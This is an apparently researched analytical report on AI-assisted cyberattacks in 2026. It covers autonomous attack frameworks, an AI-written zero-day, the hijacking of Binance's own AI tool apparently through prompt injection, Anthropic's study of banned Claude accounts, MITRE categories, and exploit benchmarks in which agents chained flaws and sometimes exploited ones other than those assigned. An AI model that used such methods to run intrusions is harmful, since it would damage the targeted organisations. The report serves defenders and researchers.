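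Some of the victims were large organisations, and may have been well defended. Martin's November article mentions reports that ARTEX was behind an October compromise of the European Commission. Google saw an attacker use Cairn during an intrusion in the American aerospace sector. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that another attacker used a customised platform built on PentAGI to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia from late August to early October. In the aerospace intrusion, AI took over separate steps of the operation. The scanning in Asia, as reported, was a search for vulnerabilities and may not have led to any break-ins.

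### The zero-day that Google attributes to AI

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Several prominent criminals were planning to use it against many victims at once. The exploit, a Python script, bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool. Google alerted the tool's maker and disrupted the plan.

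Google describes the flaw as a logic error in which the developer had written a trusted exception into the program. It has not named the product, so the example here is hypothetical. Suppose a program asks every user for a password and then a code from their phone, but skips the code for requests that appear to come from one of its own components, because the programmer assumed no outsider could send one. An attacker who has a user's password and can imitate the component doesn't need the code.

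Google has "high confidence" that a model helped both to discover the flaw and to turn it into a working exploit. One reason is the style of the script, which had many explanatory notes like those in teaching material, detailed help menus, a textbook layout and a made-up severity score. The other reason is the type of flaw. Conventional search tools feed a program malformed input until it crashes, or trace unsafe data through the code. A misplaced exception causes no crash and looks correct to these tools, but a language model can compare what the developer evidently intended with what the exception allows.

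The script's style is good evidence that a model wrote it, but weaker evidence that a model also found the flaw, because a person could have spotted the exception and then asked a chatbot for the code. The type of flaw is slight evidence that a model found it, but human reviewers also find logic mistakes by reading code. A record of the attacker's conversation with the model would settle the question, but Google probably has none, because it does not believe the attacker used Gemini, Google's own model.

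Outsiders cannot examine the flaw until the product is named. The exploit removed only one of two barriers, since attackers still needed a valid username and password. Google thinks its discovery may have prevented the exploit's use, so this may have been a planned attack rather than an intrusion. The vulnerability is clearly new, but nothing suggests a new technique in ATT&CK's sense, and with no known victim there is no attack path to assess.

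Attackers are exploiting more zero-days overall. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of 8 per month in 2025. The August count probably reflects a real change, since chance alone would produce 22 or more in only about one month in 440 if zero-days arrived independently at 11 per month. The actual odds of such a month occurring by chance are higher, because attackers often chain two flaws in one product and each counts separately.

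The figures also do not show who or what found the flaws. AI could have raised the count by helping attackers discover them or helping defenders notice attacks that exploited them. The rise is a reason not to read the agencies' finding too broadly, because the agencies describe the intrusions in which they recognised a framework, while Google counts zero-days whatever tools the attackers used.

### exploit_agent and the flaws it used

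Google reported in November that it had seen attackers deploy a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets, which it had not seen as of its September report. The evidence came from a staging server (a machine where attackers keep tools and stolen files) that the operators had left open to the internet. The server held a multi-agent framework that Google calls exploit_agent, connected to several commercial and locally run models.

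The framework monitors popular web applications for security updates. When one comes out, it compares the old and new code, works out what the change was meant to fix, drafts an exploit for the old version and runs it. People have attacked software this way for many years. For example, an update to a forum program might add a line that rejects file names containing `../`, which means "go up one folder". Anyone who reads that line can guess that the previous version let visitors read files outside the attachments folder. An attacker would then look for forums that have not installed the update.

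The software's makers had found and fixed these flaws before exploit_agent began its work, which makes them "n-days", flaws that have been public for some number of days. "Vulnerability discovery", Google's phrase for what the framework automates, here means working out what a flaw was from its fix. That is much easier than finding a previously unknown flaw, or zero-day. If a program has 500,000 lines and the update changes 20 of them, the attacker knows which 20 to read. According to Riley, Google gives a similar reason for thinking that attackers may find it more efficient to point models at n-days than to hunt for zero-days. The record number of patches in 2026 therefore gave tools like this one more to work with.

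It is harder to tell how much humans were involved. Otto describes the attack as the first that AI ran without a human at any stage. Google, in the passage Otto quotes, claims only that attackers used such tools to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". An intrusion has other stages, and the server also held scripts for reconnaissance, guessing passwords and installing webshells (small programs on a web server through which an attacker can send it commands). A person could have started those scripts by hand. Data stolen from victims was on the same server, but that doesn't prove exploit_agent stole it, because guessed passwords could have opened the same sites. A configuration file labeled the system a "pilot". This evidence makes it likely that the automated part worked at least sometimes, but doesn't show how much of the data it stole.

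Google infers from comments in the code that the operators speak Russian, but it has not named a group or a state. One comment is an instruction to enter the models' access keys "right here, not in the chat". It reads like a coding assistant's note to its user. If it is, a model may have built much of exploit_agent too. The operators would still probably be Russian speakers, since assistants usually answer in the language of the question. Victim data suggests the operators were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. One script removed rival attackers' webshells, so others had evidently been breaking into the same sort of site.

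In this case, the way the attacker ran the operation was new, and so was the procedure, because each update leads to a freshly written exploit. The vulnerabilities and techniques were already known. The main consequence for defenders is that attacks on those who have not installed an update start sooner after its release.

### The NCSC's two posts

On 1 December, a week after it called the weaknesses familiar, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The post is based on a laboratory result, which the agency called "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

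The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a cyber range called Zero Energy to resemble a well-protected company network. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no weak route for models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models got through in every completed run without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models also built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do before in its ranges.

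The two posts are factually consistent. The November post describes what attackers did to real organisations, often with what the NCSC calls "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to better ones. The December post describes what two of the strongest models could do with their cyber safeguards switched off, whereas the public gets them with those safeguards on. Attackers may well lack that capability today but gain it later.

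The NCSC's November judgement and the Zero Energy test differ on what defenders can rely on. In November the NCSC judged that good basic practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Zero Energy follows many of the recommended practices and the NCSC reviewed the design, but the models still broke in. The November judgement therefore holds for the attackers of that autumn, but it would be a mistake to extend it to an attacker with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra and no safeguards. The test produced attack paths that nobody had planted and some new procedures, but it is not evidence that any real attacker has done the same.

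### Speed and scale

The best-known measurement of speed comes from the credential theft mentioned earlier, which Google reported in September and which took under six hours. CyberInsider dates the intrusion to the second quarter of 2026, before ARTEX was public. The attacker had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and assembled the framework there. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) adds that the agents then harvested thousands of credentials, fixing faults and changing internet addresses without an operator.

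Accounts differ on what the six hours include. SiliconANGLE reports that the attacker broke in first and built the framework afterwards, while ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* puts the break-in, planning, building and theft all inside the six hours. The rate of theft is unremarkable in either case, since even 5,000 credentials in six hours is only about 14 a minute, and an ordinary script can test passwords faster than that. It is more striking that the attacker built the system and used it within a working day. Google has published no comparable time for a team without AI, so this case doesn't show how many hours the model saved. Credential theft is one of the oldest attack techniques, and the novelty lies in how the attacker ran the operation.

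Two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, show more clearly how much time defenders have. Attackers exploited them together as zero-days in late August. After the flaws became public, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. According to Riley, a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations began on the fourth day. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attack traffic across the internet, tracked the campaign, and investigators believe the attackers used models to build their exploits. The attackers gained control of an entire Windows network from one foothold within minutes.

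Suppose an organisation installs updates on one fixed day a month and the flaw becomes public on a random day. The chance that its update day falls within the first four days is

$$4/30 \approx 13\%$$

so about seven in eight such organisations would still be open when the campaign started. If attackers had been as quick as the researchers, the figure would be 29 in 30. Nothing about the second campaign was new in ATT&CK's terms: the flaws were public by then, and attackers have long gone from a single server to control of a network. Monthly updating was reasonable when exploits took weeks to appear. By KBY Technologies' account the NCSC now wants IT teams to patch in hours.

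Exploits written quickly often don't work, however. After the makers of PHP, a language that runs many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Defenders still have to spend time finding out which ones are real. Counting published exploits would therefore exaggerate how much attackers gained. According to Markovic's summary of Google's September analysis, disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August.

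CrowdStrike, the security firm that found no real gain from LAMEHUG's model, reported in October that simple tools were enough for attackers, whose main limit was the number of tokens they could pay for. That agrees with the NCSC's view that the hacking tools add nothing new. It also means that attackers can scale up an operation by spending more. At the prices in the iPhone certificate campaign, doubling the number of attempts costs very little. If money is the limit, cheaper models will lead to more attacks even if they are no more capable than the old ones.

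Google observes that current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in traffic and code. It expects later tools to be quieter, and the NCSC warns that they may be harder to detect if their makers prioritise stealth. Attackers could already make today's frameworks quieter by having them pause between steps and make fewer attempts, but they would lose some speed.

### The Binance theft

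The largest theft of the autumn depended more on the victim's AI than on the attackers' AI. The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, and that the FBI blamed North Korea. A November report by Futurism on Binance's own investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

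In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the only new element was the hijacked AI tool, which belonged to Binance, and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the attack path was new because it ran through a kind of system that few companies had until recently. Whether the technique was also new depends on how the hackers took over the tool. Slipping instructions into text that the model reads is a much newer technique than logging in with a stolen password.

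Segal's point is useful beyond this case because a headline about an AI cyberattack can refer to the attacker's tools or the victim's, and the two need different defences. A company could detect every framework on the market and still lose money through an assistant it had given too many permissions. The months of deception in this case were also nearly the opposite of ARTEX's fast, noisy searching, and seem to have earned far more.

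### How investigators know that AI was used

An intruder's commands look the same in a log whether a person or a model chose them. Investigators therefore infer the use of AI from other evidence, some of which is much stronger than the rest.

| Evidence | Example | What it can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt inside the malware | PROMPTSPY | The program depends on a particular model | Whether the model made it more effective |
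| An AI company's account records | GTG-1002 | What the operators asked for and what the model did | Work done by hand or with other companies' models |
| The attackers' own server | exploit_agent | Tools, settings and stolen files | Which tool was used on which victim |
| The style of the code | The zero-day reported in May | A model probably wrote it | Who had the idea or found the flaw |
| Pace and pattern in the victim's logs | Bursts of varied attempts | The attack was automated | Whether a model or an ordinary script chose the steps |

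PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones, is the simplest case because its use of AI is visible in the code and doesn't have to be inferred from the code's style. The code contains a fixed prompt and the name of the Gemini model it uses. The malware sends the model a description of the screen, and the model replies with where to tap or swipe.

Code style can still reveal AI use when attackers are careless. Google found two malware families in Russian-linked intrusions in Ukraine, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that were padded with harmless code to hide their purpose. CANFAIL contains comments identifying which blocks are never used, apparently because the author asked a model for filler and left its explanations in. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. The padding is a novelty in procedure because it changes the code but not the technique. Asking the model to omit the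 comments would have removed most of the evidence in CANFAIL. Stylistic signs also become weaker evidence each year, because ordinary programmers now use the same assistants and their code has the same tidy comments.

Speed alone is weaker evidence of AI than it seems, because vulnerability scanners were sending thousands of requests a minute long before language models existed. A better sign is a quick follow-up that fits what the attacker has just found, such as trying a stolen key within seconds on the one service it opens. Investigators need detailed records in chronological order to see this.

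Victims often lack the records that would show how an intruder got in. A web server's standard log usually records the address a visitor requested but not the data sent with the request, which may contain the exploit. Logs also get overwritten, and intruders may delete them or switch off the security software that produces them. Without records of the first break-in, an investigator cannot tell whether the intruder used a known flaw or an unknown one. The investigator is then likely to report no known cause, or to blame whatever unpatched flaw they find on the server afterwards, so incomplete records tend to make attacks look more familiar than they were.

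Careless attackers are also much easier to identify, and a rough calculation shows how far this could distort the picture. Suppose that AI helps in 1,000 intrusions. In 900 of them the attacker runs a noisy public framework against known flaws, and in 100 a careful attacker uses an unknown flaw quietly. If investigators recognise the AI in 30% of the noisy cases and 2% of the quiet ones, they record 270 of the first kind and 2 of the second. Quiet attacks then make up

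$$2/272 \approx 0.7\%$$

of the record, although they are 10% of the intrusions. The numbers are invented, and there may be hardly any quiet cases. But the field record would look almost the same either way, so it is poor evidence that they are rare. Much of what is public about ARTEX and exploit_agent comes from operators who left their own machines open, and these are unlikely to be the most skilled people using AI.

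Publicity has the opposite effect, because an incident involving a forgotten password seldom gets its own report, whereas a "first" does. Many of the organisations that announce firsts also sell protection. Google owns Mandiant, which investigates intrusions for a fee, and CrowdStrike and Microsoft sell security software. Their findings are still worth considering because they have the best data, and Google itself reported that the frameworks are noisy and the intrusion methods old. But their commercial interest is a reason to check what a word like "autonomous" covers in each case, as with exploit_agent. The agencies have a leaning too. The NCSC has long urged organisations to get the basics right, and a finding that attackers exploit familiar weaknesses supports its existing advice.

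To measure what AI changes, investigators would compare intrusions that used it with similar ones that did not. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If he is right, intrusions without AI will become harder to find. Investigators could instead use intrusions from before 2025 for comparison, but defences, software and victims have also changed since then.

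## What a year of banned AI accounts shows

An AI company can see what attackers asked its model to do, which victims and outside investigators usually can't. In June 2026 Guru and colleagues analysed such records for 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned from its Claude models for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Many of the requests came from people preparing an attack, so the records include activity that may never have reached a victim.

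Anthropic banned more than these 832 accounts in the same period, but the study includes only those with enough detail to compare with ATT&CK. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators found all the banned accounts, and nobody knows how the accounts they missed differ. The study also covers a single provider and ended before ARTEX appeared. If an attacker switched to another company's model partway through, as one ARTEX operator did, Anthropic would see only the part of the attack before the switch.

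### From account records to technique counts

Anthropic summarized each account's activity, then extracted the tactics, techniques and procedures from each summary and matched them to entries in ATT&CK version 18, the current release at the time. This gave 13,873 observations across 482 different techniques and sub-techniques, covering all 14 tactics in that version.

That is 16.7 observations per account, close to the median of 16 different techniques per account. An observation is therefore probably one technique used by one account, regardless of how many times. If so, a user who asked for one disguised script counts the same as one who asked for five hundred, and the data show how many of these accounts used Claude for each technique but not how often.

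| Use of Claude | ATT&CK entry or tactic | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing malware | Develop Capabilities: Malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | Obfuscated Files or Information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | Data from Local System | 55.9% |
| Switching off or bypassing security tools | Impair Defenses | 54.9% |
| Hiding code inside a running program | Process Injection | 30.3% |
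| Moving to other machines in the network | Lateral Movement (a tactic) | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare tools, and few (54 of the 832 accounts, or 6.5%) used it to move through a network. That percentage is a poor estimate of how often AI helps attackers who have already broken in, because many of the others probably never got into a network. If only 100 of the 832 did, the 54 would be more than half of them. Anthropic also bans accounts when it catches them, so someone banned while writing malware can't later ask Claude for help with lateral movement.

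### A score that adds

Anthropic scored each account from 0 to 100 on what it calls the AI Risk Enablement Score. Up to 35 points are for the threat the user poses: how clear the malicious intent is, how skilled the user seems, what threat intelligence is available and how the account tried to avoid detection. Up to 35 more are for what the model could contribute to the requested harm and how risky the interface is. Claude Code and direct programmatic access get the most interface points because they let users automate actions. The last 30 points are for actual or potential impact, which safety classifiers (programs that sort requests by risk) and human investigators assess.

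Conventional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them should fail. Guru and colleagues add their scores instead, because they want to identify every account that deserves a defender's attention, including those whose attack hasn't happened yet. Suppose a plainly malicious user gets Claude to write working malware, and the account scores 25 for threat, 30 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact because nobody knows of a victim. Adding the scores gives 55, but multiplying them gives zero, the same as for a harmless account. In their other example, a beginner experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. The beginner has no malicious intent, but Anthropic would still want to know.

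Adding the points works well for deciding what to look at, but the total doesn't show where they came from. An experienced criminal who got little help from Claude might score 35 + 10 + 5, and a beginner who got a great deal might score 5 + 35 + 10, for the same total of 50. A rise in scores can therefore come from more dangerous users, a more helpful model or more visible damage.

Anthropic designed the score, applied it and published the results, and its model Claude graded the users' skill from their prompts and tools. Guru and colleagues checked whether the skill grade was driving the results. When they removed it from the score, the accounts stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96, and the top six did not change places. This check doesn't show that outside investigators would give the same points for intent or impact. They could test that by scoring a sample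 of the anonymised summaries without seeing Anthropic's marks.

About 80% of the users misused Claude Code. Those who used only the chat window had much the same risk scores as those who used only coding tools or programmatic access, which is odd because chat users get fewer points for their interface. Unless those points hardly matter, chat users must have scored higher on something else. They may have had to do something more alarming before Anthropic noticed them, in which case the similar scores come partly from how Anthropic found the accounts.

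### The jump between half-years

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study period to 56.1% in the second, a relative increase of about 67%. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations with less effort.

They concede that better detection may have contributed, possibly a lot, because investigators can add points to a score only for what they have evidence of. If an investigator traces a victim in January but would have missed one the previous June, the January account can get a higher impact score for the same behaviour. Anthropic also released stronger Claude models during the year, and a stronger model can help more with the same request.

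A modest change in scores can also cause a large change in the share of accounts above a cut-off. If we assume the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average rise of about 6 points would raise the share from 33.5% to 56.1%. The jump could therefore have happened without a typical account changing much.

Users' requests also changed little. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, and the most common techniques stayed roughly the same. Guru and colleagues point to a "subtle directional shift" towards work inside a victim's network. Account Discovery (finding out which user accounts exist) rose 8.9% and Automated Exfiltration rose 6.2%, while Develop Capabilities fell 12% and Phishing 8.6%.

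They don't say whether these are relative changes or percentage points, and the difference is large for a rare technique. Suppose each half had 416 accounts and 10% of the first 416, about 42, used Claude for automated exfiltration. A relative rise of 6.2% would bring the number to 44, while a rise of 6.2 percentage points would bring it to 67. Chance alone could easily move such a count by six, so only the larger rise would be hard to dismiss. The phrase "increase in occurrences" suggests relative changes. If so, the shift in techniques is too small to explain the jump in risk, and more of the jump probably comes from the other things that affect the score.

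### Thirty techniques and a score of 100

The number of techniques an attacker used was only weakly correlated with the risk score (r = 0.27) and accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores (r² ≈ 0.07). Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also reports that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A long list of techniques once suggested a capable, well-funded group, but a beginner can now get such a list by asking an AI.

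GTG-1002, the espionage group whose framework let Claude carry out most of an intrusion, received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to the way it combined the techniques. In one intrusion, Claude used a flaw in a public web server to pass commands into the victim's cloud network, collected keys and access tokens there, and used them to reach other systems. It changed its approach when it encountered unexpected parts of the network, such as a system for signing software images.

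The comparison shows that a count of techniques misses what made GTG-1002 dangerous, but it is weaker evidence that orchestration, meaning the agent's choice and chaining of steps, explains the score of 100. An account needs full marks for threat, the model's contribution and impact to score 100. A probable state group with clear intent, a coding agent and confirmed victims in government would score very high even if its operators had chosen every step themselves. To test whether orchestration explains the score, Anthropic would need to compare GTG-1002 with a similar group that had similar victims but used Claude only as an assistant.

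Lateral movement was a better marker of risk than technique count. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for all accounts. Some of this gap may come from the scoring method, since using a model inside a victim's network can earn impact points. Some of the finer comparisons rest on very few cases. Remote Services is among the techniques that were three to five times as common in the highest-risk group, yet fewer than 12 accounts used Claude for it.

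### Why everything fitted

All 13,873 observations fitted an existing ATT&CK category, but this is weak evidence that attackers did nothing new with AI. The method matches each action to the entry that describes it best, and ATT&CK's categories are so broad that there is nearly always one that fits.

Prompt injection means giving an AI model text that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. ATT&CK had no technique by that name until October 2026. If one of the 832 users had asked Claude to help with prompt injection in 2025, Anthropic would have had to put the request under another heading or leave it out, and the data would still have appeared to fit ATT&CK perfectly.

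A study looking for new techniques would let its coders answer "none of these", have two people code each action separately, and publish the cases on which they disagreed. If only 1% of the actions fit no category, that would still leave about 139 to read closely. Working from summaries also makes coders less likely to find something new, because whoever writes a summary tends to use familiar terms and may leave out the unusual detail that would have made an action hard to classify.

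Guru and colleagues argue that the catalogue is missing the behaviour that matters most, so they don't treat the fit as proof that nothing was new. They noticed the gap by examining GTG-1002 closely and would not have found it from the counts alone.

### Verizon's reading of the same accounts

The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a widely read annual report on data breaches. The 2026 edition, announced on 19 May in Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), used eleven months of Anthropic's data. The security company SOCRadar puts the number of threat actors at 793, with a median of 15 techniques each and 40 to 50 for some.

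Anthropic added a twelfth month for its own study, which brought the total to 832 accounts. The first eleven months averaged about 72 accounts, and the last added only 39. Investigations take time, so the last month may have been incomplete. But a monthly count that depends so much on when investigators finish is a poor basis for Guru and colleagues' statement that the number of attackers using AI is growing. The growth may well be real, but it can't be measured from a selected set of banned accounts.

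Verizon tried to measure how unusual the techniques were, which is a better test of novelty than whether they fit the ATT&CK catalogue. According to TechTarget, a technology news publisher, less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. theCUBE Research's *Verizon's 2026 DBIR and the Gap Between Risk and Response* (2026) explains that "uncommon" here means having few earlier examples in malware. An old technique can still be rare by this measure, and a technique that isn't in ATT&CK can't be counted as rare.

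The figure is also hard to interpret without the same figure for attackers who had never used AI. Their share would be low too, because rare techniques are rare by definition. If it were 1%, then 2.5% would suggest that AI leads attackers to use rare techniques more often, and if it were 5%, less often. If the 2.5% applies to all the observations, it could still amount to around 330 actions, any of which might be worth a closer look.

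Verizon concluded that AI's main effect so far is operational. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes it as saying that "defensive postures don't need to be reinvented today", though they have to keep pace with faster and more adaptive attackers. This agrees with what CISA and the NCSC later reported from real intrusions. It also differs less from Anthropic's view than it first seems, because Verizon asked whether defenders already know how to detect the individual steps, while Anthropic asked what made a few attackers much more dangerous than the rest.

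Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of the breaches Verizon analysed, the first time this method overtook stolen credentials. Exploitation also made up 32% of the initial access techniques that attackers asked Claude about, behind phishing at 44%. Both figures appear in coverage of the Verizon report and are easy to confuse. The 31% covers breaches of all kinds, most with no known link to Claude, so its similarity to the 32% is not evidence that AI caused the rise in exploitation.

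### Should orchestration have its own ID?

Guru and colleagues list three behaviours that have no ATT&CK ID: an AI running the whole sequence of an attack, deciding in real time where to go next, and carrying out steps without a person. They want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing techniques. They argue that naming these behaviours would help defenders share and compare them. A company that receives a list of GTG-1002's 30 techniques could reasonably rank the group alongside dozens of less dangerous attackers.

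The opposing view is that orchestration is a way of running techniques, not a technique itself. *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), from the Russian security company Positive Technologies, takes roughly this position, on the grounds that ATT&CK describes behaviour rather than the tools behind it and that AI leaves the underlying actions unchanged. Stealing a password from memory is credential dumping whether a person, a script or a model initiates it. ATT&CK has also never had an entry for good team leadership, although a well-led intrusion is more dangerous than a badly led one.

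Orchestration only partly meets MITRE's criteria for new entries, which cover the attacker's aim, how attackers perform the behaviour, and how defenders can detect and mitigate it. Orchestration has no aim of its own, since the agent pursues whatever the operator wants, but attackers do perform it differently from manual work. Detection is the hard part, because a rule would have to recognise a long run of quick, well-fitted steps rather than a single command.

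Automated Exfiltration is also a precedent for naming automation. It has its own ID, even though attackers also exfiltrate data by hand. But it covers one kind of action with a fairly recognisable trace, such as regular data transfers. An entry for orchestration would cover every stage of an intrusion, and defenders would probably learn little from it about what to look for.

The case against a new technique ID seems stronger, but MITRE could still record on ATT&CK's campaign pages how much of the work an AI directed and where people made the decisions. That would be close to the cross-cutting category Guru and colleagues ask for, without adding a box to defenders' charts that few of them could ever fill. AI companies would have to supply much of the evidence, because they can see the requests.

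### What MITRE has changed

In June 2026 Anthropic was already in talks with MITRE about the question. By then MITRE had added some entries for attackers' use of AI. Its April 2026 release included Query Public AI Services, for attackers who research targets with a chatbot, and Generate Content, which covers fake personas and other material whether or not an AI made it. *Query Public AI Services* gives the example of Kimsuky, a North Korean group that used language models to identify think tanks and experts to target with phishing. Both entries came out before Anthropic's study, so they can't be a response to it.

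The Artificial Intelligence entry under Obtain Capabilities comes closest to covering GTG-1002's agent. MITRE lists the group there because it obtained access to Claude Code. The same entry lists LAMEHUG, malware that gets commands from a model, and a group that apparently used AI to make images for its campaign. The chart therefore marks an attacker who generated images the same way as one whose agent ran most of an intrusion.

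MITRE also has a campaign page for GTG-1002's operation, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, which assigns the operation's steps to existing techniques. For example, it lists Claude's queries to a database's user tables as Account Discovery. The orchestration appears in the campaign's name and in the comments beside the techniques but has no technique ID of its own, so in practice MITRE's page follows the opposing view.

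MITRE went further on AI in its October 2026 release, adding techniques that it describes as AI-focused and AI-enabled, along with a campaign page for the AI-assisted breach of the Mexican government. Rees's study guide, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, marks Direct Prompt Injection, Indirect Prompt Injection and Anti-Automation Evasion as new. The two prompt injection entries cover attacks on someone else's AI, and none of the three covers an agent that runs an intrusion.

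The activity described in the entries about attackers' own AI remains hard to detect. MITRE's *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026) warns that much of it happens where the target can't see it, and suggests that defenders focus on related stages of an attack, such as initial access.

The April release also makes Anthropic's figures harder to compare with later ones. The most common tactic in the study, found in 84.4% of accounts, was Defense Evasion, which MITRE had split in two by the time the study came out. MITRE has also removed the Impair Defenses entry, which applied to more than half of the accounts. Anyone who repeats the study with the current catalogue will have to convert the old categories first, or the largest change in the results will come from MITRE's new categories.

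MITRE keeps a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, argue that ordinary security models remain essential but miss some attack paths that AI systems create. Their project added techniques, mitigations and case studies to ATLAS, and a filter for how mature each technique is. ATLAS is meant for incidents like the Binance theft, in which hackers hijacked the company's own AI tool.

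GTG-1002 fits ATLAS less well, because it used AI to attack ordinary networks. ATLAS has an entry for attackers who obtain generative AI, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Generative AI*, and the uses it lists include writing malware, making deepfakes and generating malicious commands. This entry is more specific than ATT&CK's Artificial Intelligence entry, but it still classifies the model as something the attacker acquired, so an analyst would have to describe in prose how much of the attack the model ran.

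## How offensive capability is measured in tests

Testers measure the most a model can do by giving it a target and a goal, usually with the filters against hacking requests switched off, and counting how often it succeeds. Requests from the banned accounts are a poor guide to this limit because most of the people behind them wanted help with particular jobs. The table lists the four main kinds of test, from least to most realistic.

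| Test | What the agent receives | What counts as success | What could be new in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | A small program or website with a planted flaw | Retrieving a secret string, the "flag" | The procedure |
| Exploit-writing benchmark | A real program and a known flaw in it | Running code that the program should not allow | The procedure, sometimes a vulnerability |
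| Cyber range | A simulated network, often with a foothold on one machine | Reaching the final goal | The procedure, and the path if the designer left it open |
| Live network | A real organisation's network and rules for the test | Flaws that other people can confirm | The vulnerability, path, procedure and way of running the operation |

An agent could use a new technique (in ATT&CK's sense) in any of these tests, but the score would not show it. A captured flag proves only that the agent got in, so someone has to read the record of the run to learn how.

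### Puzzles and task length

The designer of a capture-the-flag puzzle already knows the flaw, so solving the puzzle can't reveal a new vulnerability. AISI, the British institute that built the Zero Energy range, has 95 short tasks in four tiers of difficulty that test the same skills. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 around 50%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

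AISI also expresses these results as the time a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length of time had doubled about every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well above the trend. The tasks can't be used to measure how far above, because only six of them take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

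Tests that models have nearly solved also hide differences between them. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on the puzzles, but Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits. This difference became visible only when harder tests came out.

### From a crash to a working exploit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could turn a flaw that crashes a program into an exploit that gives an attacker access.

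In one run, GPT-5.4 received five lines of JavaScript that triggered a flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. In the version of V8 that people use, the lines produced only a harmless error. The agent worked out the cause and changed the input until V8 read memory beyond the end of an object. It built on this until it could read memory anywhere in the process. It then found the address of the system function that starts other programs and planted false data that made V8 call that function.

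ExploitGym has 898 tasks, each with a real flaw. There are 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the V8 JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. To succeed, it must read a secret that it can reach only by running unauthorised code. A second AI agent then checks that the first used the assigned flaw.

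An agent's test results can depend heavily on how much information it is given. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, cites an early experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of serious known flaws when given their public descriptions and 7% without them.

In May 2026, with two hours per task and the usual defences off, Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. None of the other four models solved more than 15. Wang and colleagues then switched on standard defences, such as loading the program at an unpredictable memory address, and reran the tasks each model had solved. Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157 again, and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120. Part of the drop may be due to chance, since an agent that solves a task once won't always solve it again.

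The agents got past the defences with methods already known to people who write exploits. For example, some agents overwrote only the part of an address that stays the same when the program moves in memory. The exploits combined published ideas into new procedures.

In the same test, Mythos Preview captured 69 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 90 by exploiting a flaw other than the one assigned. Often the agent found a better flaw nearby. In a few cases it rejected the assigned flaw as useless and searched the program for another. Some of these flaws were probably already on record, because the programs were old versions, but the agents showed they could search for an exploitable flaw without being told where it was.

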